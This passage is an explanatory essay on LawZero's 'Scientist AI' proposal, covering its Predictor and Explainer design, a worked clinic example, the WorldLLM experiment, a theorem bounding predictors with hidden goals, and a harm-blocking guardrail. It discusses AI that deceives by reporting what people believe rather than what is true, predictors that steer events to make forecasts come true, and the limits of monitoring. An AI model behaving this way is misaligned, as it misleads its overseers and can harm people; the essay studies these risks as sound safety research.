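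The Predictor can also answer directly, without using any sentences from the Explainer. Even when it does use them, the last term of the formula contains x, so the network may use details of the context that the sentences leave out, just as a language model can bypass its chain of thought. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in which every prediction must pass through a readable causal model. This would remove the bypass if the designers could enforce it.

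### A patient's report

In an invented example, a clinic finds that a patient prescribed blood pressure tablets still has high blood pressure. The patient writes on a form, "I take my tablets every day." The measurement is a factual observation, and the patient's sentence is a communication act. The Explainer generates two possible causes of the high blood pressure: the tablets are too weak, or the patient often skips them.

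Suppose these causes start with probabilities of 40% and 60%. Patients who take their tablets daily would write that sentence 95% of the time, and patients who skip them would write it 50% of the time. Multiplying gives

0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 and 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

so the probability that the tablets are too weak rises to 0.38 / 0.68 ≈ 56%. A blood test then finds no trace of the drug. This happens to 2% of patients who take the tablets, through laboratory errors, and to 40% of those who skip them:

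0.38 × 0.02 = 0.0076 and 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12

The probability that the tablets are too weak falls to 0.0076 / 0.1276 ≈ 6%. The doctor wants to know whether stronger tablets would control the pressure. Suppose the chance that they would is 60% if the current tablets are too weak and 10% if the patient skips them.

| Statement | Before the form | After the form | After the blood test |
|---|---|---|---|
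| The tablets are too weak | 40% | 56% | 6% |
| The patient often skips them | 60% | 44% | 94% |
| Stronger tablets would work | 30% | 38% | 13% |

The two causes are part of the calculation, so if the doctor learns that the laboratory mixed up the samples and removes the test result, the answer goes back to 38%. The example also shows why the system separates claims from facts. The patient may well repeat the claim if someone asks again, but the probability that it is true is only 6%.

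### Does the sentence mean what it says?

LawZero hopes that this separation will avoid most of the reporter problem, in which a model trained to report a predictor's information learns to report what people would believe instead. In the vault example, "a guard says the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is in the vault" would be separate variables with separate probabilities. Nobody would need to train a reporter to translate activations, because the hypothesis would already be in English. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that such a system's answers might omit some of its knowledge, but that people could trust it when it was highly confident. He added that this guarantee holds only as data and computing power grow without limit.

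Writing facts in a separate form from claims doesn't ensure that the model uses words with their ordinary meaning. On most topics the training text contains only people's claims, so the variable "X is true" has no correct labels. Suppose the model comes to use "the diamond is in the vault" to mean "the camera shows a diamond". That reading predicts the guards' reports better than the real meaning does, because the guards report what they see on camera. If a thief took the diamond and left a picture of it in front of the lens, the model would give the sentence a high probability, just as the human simulator would. Because the sentence is labelled as fact, a reader would conclude that the diamond was safe.

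Bengio and colleagues reply that other uses of the same words would fix their meaning. If the diamond is in the vault, a scale under it should show its weight, no dealer should be selling it, and a French translation of the sentence should also be true. If the sentence meant only that the diamond appears on camera, the model would need a special exception for each of these, and training favours shorter hypotheses. The argument is reasonable where the data contain evidence that separates the two meanings. If the thieves also fool the scale and never sell the diamond, both meanings fit the data equally well. The researchers want the model to become uncertain in such cases, but they set this as a design requirement and have not shown a model doing it.

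When someone asked Bengio after his talk which part of the plan might prove hardest, he named this one and said he couldn't completely rule out a drift in meaning. He suggested checking whether the model uses sentences as an ordinary language model would. That could catch gross errors but would probably miss a human simulator, since ordinary language models also learn from what people say. The 2026 paper suggests more tests, including paraphrases, contradictions, and pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim. The paired questions are the most promising, especially on topics where people are known to be wrong, because there a human simulator would give the same answer to both.

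### WorldLLM, a small working example

Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, built a system in which written hypotheses steer a language model's predictions. It isn't a LawZero project, and it keeps one set of hypotheses at a time instead of giving each a probability. The setting is a text game in which water makes seeds grow, a small herbivore needs one grown plant to grow, and a big herbivore needs two. The system has three parts:

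- The *Statistician*, a language model, reads the current hypotheses, the situation and an action, and gives probabilities for what happens next.
- The *Scientist*, which uses the same small model, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, rewrites the hypotheses after reading recent results.
- The *Experimenter* chooses the actions. One version earns a reward for finding outcomes that the Statistician predicted badly.

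A set of hypotheses H receives the score

score(H) = Σ log P(s′ | s, a, H)

where s is the situation, a the action and s′ what actually happened. The system always accepts a rewrite with a higher score. It accepts a worse one with probability e^(new score − old score), so a rewrite that scores one point lower gets through 37% of the time. These occasional steps backwards help the search leave a set of hypotheses that no small change would improve.

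The table shows how often the true outcome was among the three valid outcomes the model rated most likely. Results for the versions that used hypotheses are averages over eight runs. In the "curriculum" version, the researchers wrote the Experimenter's actions themselves, moving from easy events to hard ones. The last column shows results for the same language model without hypotheses, after the researchers retrained its weights on the data from the curiosity-driven version.

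| Event | No hypotheses | Random actions | Curiosity | Curriculum | Retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up one object | 100% | 48% | 67% | 88% | 100% |
| Holding two objects | 0% | 7% | 34% | 0% | 100% |
| Growing a plant | 0% | 18% | 74% | 85% | 100% |
| Growing a small herbivore | 0% | 0% | 2% | 60% | 100% |
| Growing a big herbivore | 0% | 4% | 29% | 54% | 100% |

The sentences clearly affected the predictions, since the model's weights stayed the same in the first four columns. They also made the model worse at predicting the easiest event in the table. The results varied widely between runs, and the test set contained only three cases of a big herbivore growing, so the figures in the last row are rough.

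Retraining the weights gave perfect scores. In this game, storing the knowledge as sentences was 26 points less accurate for plants and 71 points less accurate for big herbivores than training the weights on the same data.

The study also has some evidence about how the hypotheses affected the model. In an example where a plant grew, they raised the probability of every possible outcome, not just the correct one, so they were probably teaching the model the game's style of writing as well as its rules. When the researchers changed the wording of the game's messages, the model with hypotheses scored 0% on all three growing events. The retrained model also did much worse, but it still scored 7%, 21% and 67%. Some hypotheses had included examples in the old wording. Someone who read them as general rules about water and seeds would have misjudged their effect on the model.

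Levy and colleagues expect that using a stronger model and favoring short hypotheses would produce better ones. Phi-3-mini is tiny by current standards, so its failure to find general rules is weak evidence that a leading model would also fail.

### What LawZero has proved

LawZero's mathematical results concern safety more than explanation. They depend on a rule called *consequence-invariance*, under which training may reward the Predictor for fitting past data but never for what its answers cause. A predictor rewarded for its accuracy after release could learn to influence events so that its predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates this danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

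The design also includes a *guardrail*. Before the system releases an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of a harm the designers have specified. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the user gets no answer.

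The main theorem in the 2026 paper is about predictors that would be dangerous even behind the guardrail. At any point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If the random networks from which training might start are grouped by their training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is a limit on how much training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

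The proof is short, and its result depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. For R, they imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each user. If 1% of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

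They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network's mistakes often share a cause. If one network in 1,000 underestimated every kind of slow psychological harm, that single fault could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and R would be about one in 1,000. The researchers note that experiments could show R is too large, but could not establish on their own that it is small.

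The theorem covers only hidden goals in the Predictor, not ordinary mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that developers build on top of it. It measures harm by the Bayesian posterior, which leaves out hazards that the data don't reveal. It also doesn't show that the Explainer's sentences mean what readers think they mean.

The paper's main result on accuracy is that, with enough training, the Predictor rarely gives overconfident answers, such as assigning more than 95% probability to an answer when the posterior assigns it less than 90%. But the proof assumes that the Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask, so it can't show that real training would make this happen.

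### Accuracy, safety and the missing experiments

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, claims that "there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The reasoning is that a deceptive predictor would have to depart from the posterior on many questions, and training penalises such departures just as it penalises ordinary errors. The press release says that this case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

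"Accuracy" here means closeness to the posterior. A designer choosing between models would instead want to know whether a Scientist AI would predict as well as an ordinary language model trained with the same computing power. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could in principle, because sorting the text removes no information, but they haven't tested this. The guardrail makes the system safer by withholding answers, but this also makes it less useful, even if every answer it releases is accurate.

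No published experiment fills this gap. In the experimental paper on LawZero's research page, which addresses a different question, researchers disturbed the activations of ordinary language models and found that the models could often identify the affected sentence. The 2026 paper lists requirements for sorting text into facts and claims but gives no finished method, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way.

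In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that LawZero planned to train small models (fewer than about ten billion weights) from scratch and also to retrain existing models. Retraining is cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees apply only to models trained from scratch.

### Objections and replies

One worry about the proposal is its cost. Wiblin suggested that using a Scientist AI to monitor an ordinary model would about double the computing power a developer needs, and Bengio roughly agreed. He added that a monitor could be smaller because it specialises in predicting harm. A full agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models, and LawZero can't afford that much. At the time, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy.

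Bengio expects training to cost about as much as training an ordinary model, because it would use the same kinds of network and the same raw text. That estimate seems to leave out the work of sorting the entire training text and of running the network several times for each answer to average over several explanations. Critics fear that the system will arrive too late to matter. Bengio replies that an early version without the guarantees could still serve as a guardrail and gain some time.

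Another objection is that a system can't learn causes just by reading. As with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, a pattern in hospital records may only reflect how doctors treated people. To find out what a treatment does, someone has to vary who receives it. Bengio replies that the training data can include the results of actions by other people or programs, which would cover past drug trials. A separate agent could also use the Predictor to choose new experiments, with the guardrail blocking harmful ones.

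This answers the objection for causes that have already been tested. For untested causes, an honest predictor would have to remain uncertain until someone ran the experiment, and the theorem doesn't cover an agent that chooses experiments. WorldLLM suggests that the choice of experiments matters a great deal. Its hypotheses predicted plant growth far better with the curriculum than with random actions, although whoever wrote the curriculum already knew the game's rules.

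The last objection is that nobody knows how to translate everything a network has learned into statements about the world. Some proposals for safe AI require a mathematical definition of harm, which Bengio considers essentially impossible for matters involving people and society. He relies on ordinary language instead. If a sentence about harm can be read in several ways, the Predictor should become less certain and the guardrail more cautious.

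That helps with vague sentences but not with knowledge that no sentence expresses. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network may hold beliefs it can't put into words, and that this leaves the reporter problem only partly solved. A network that recognised tumours from patterns no radiologist has described could still use the sentence "this shadow is malignant", but the step from the scan to the sentence would stay unexplained, as it does in a concept bottleneck.
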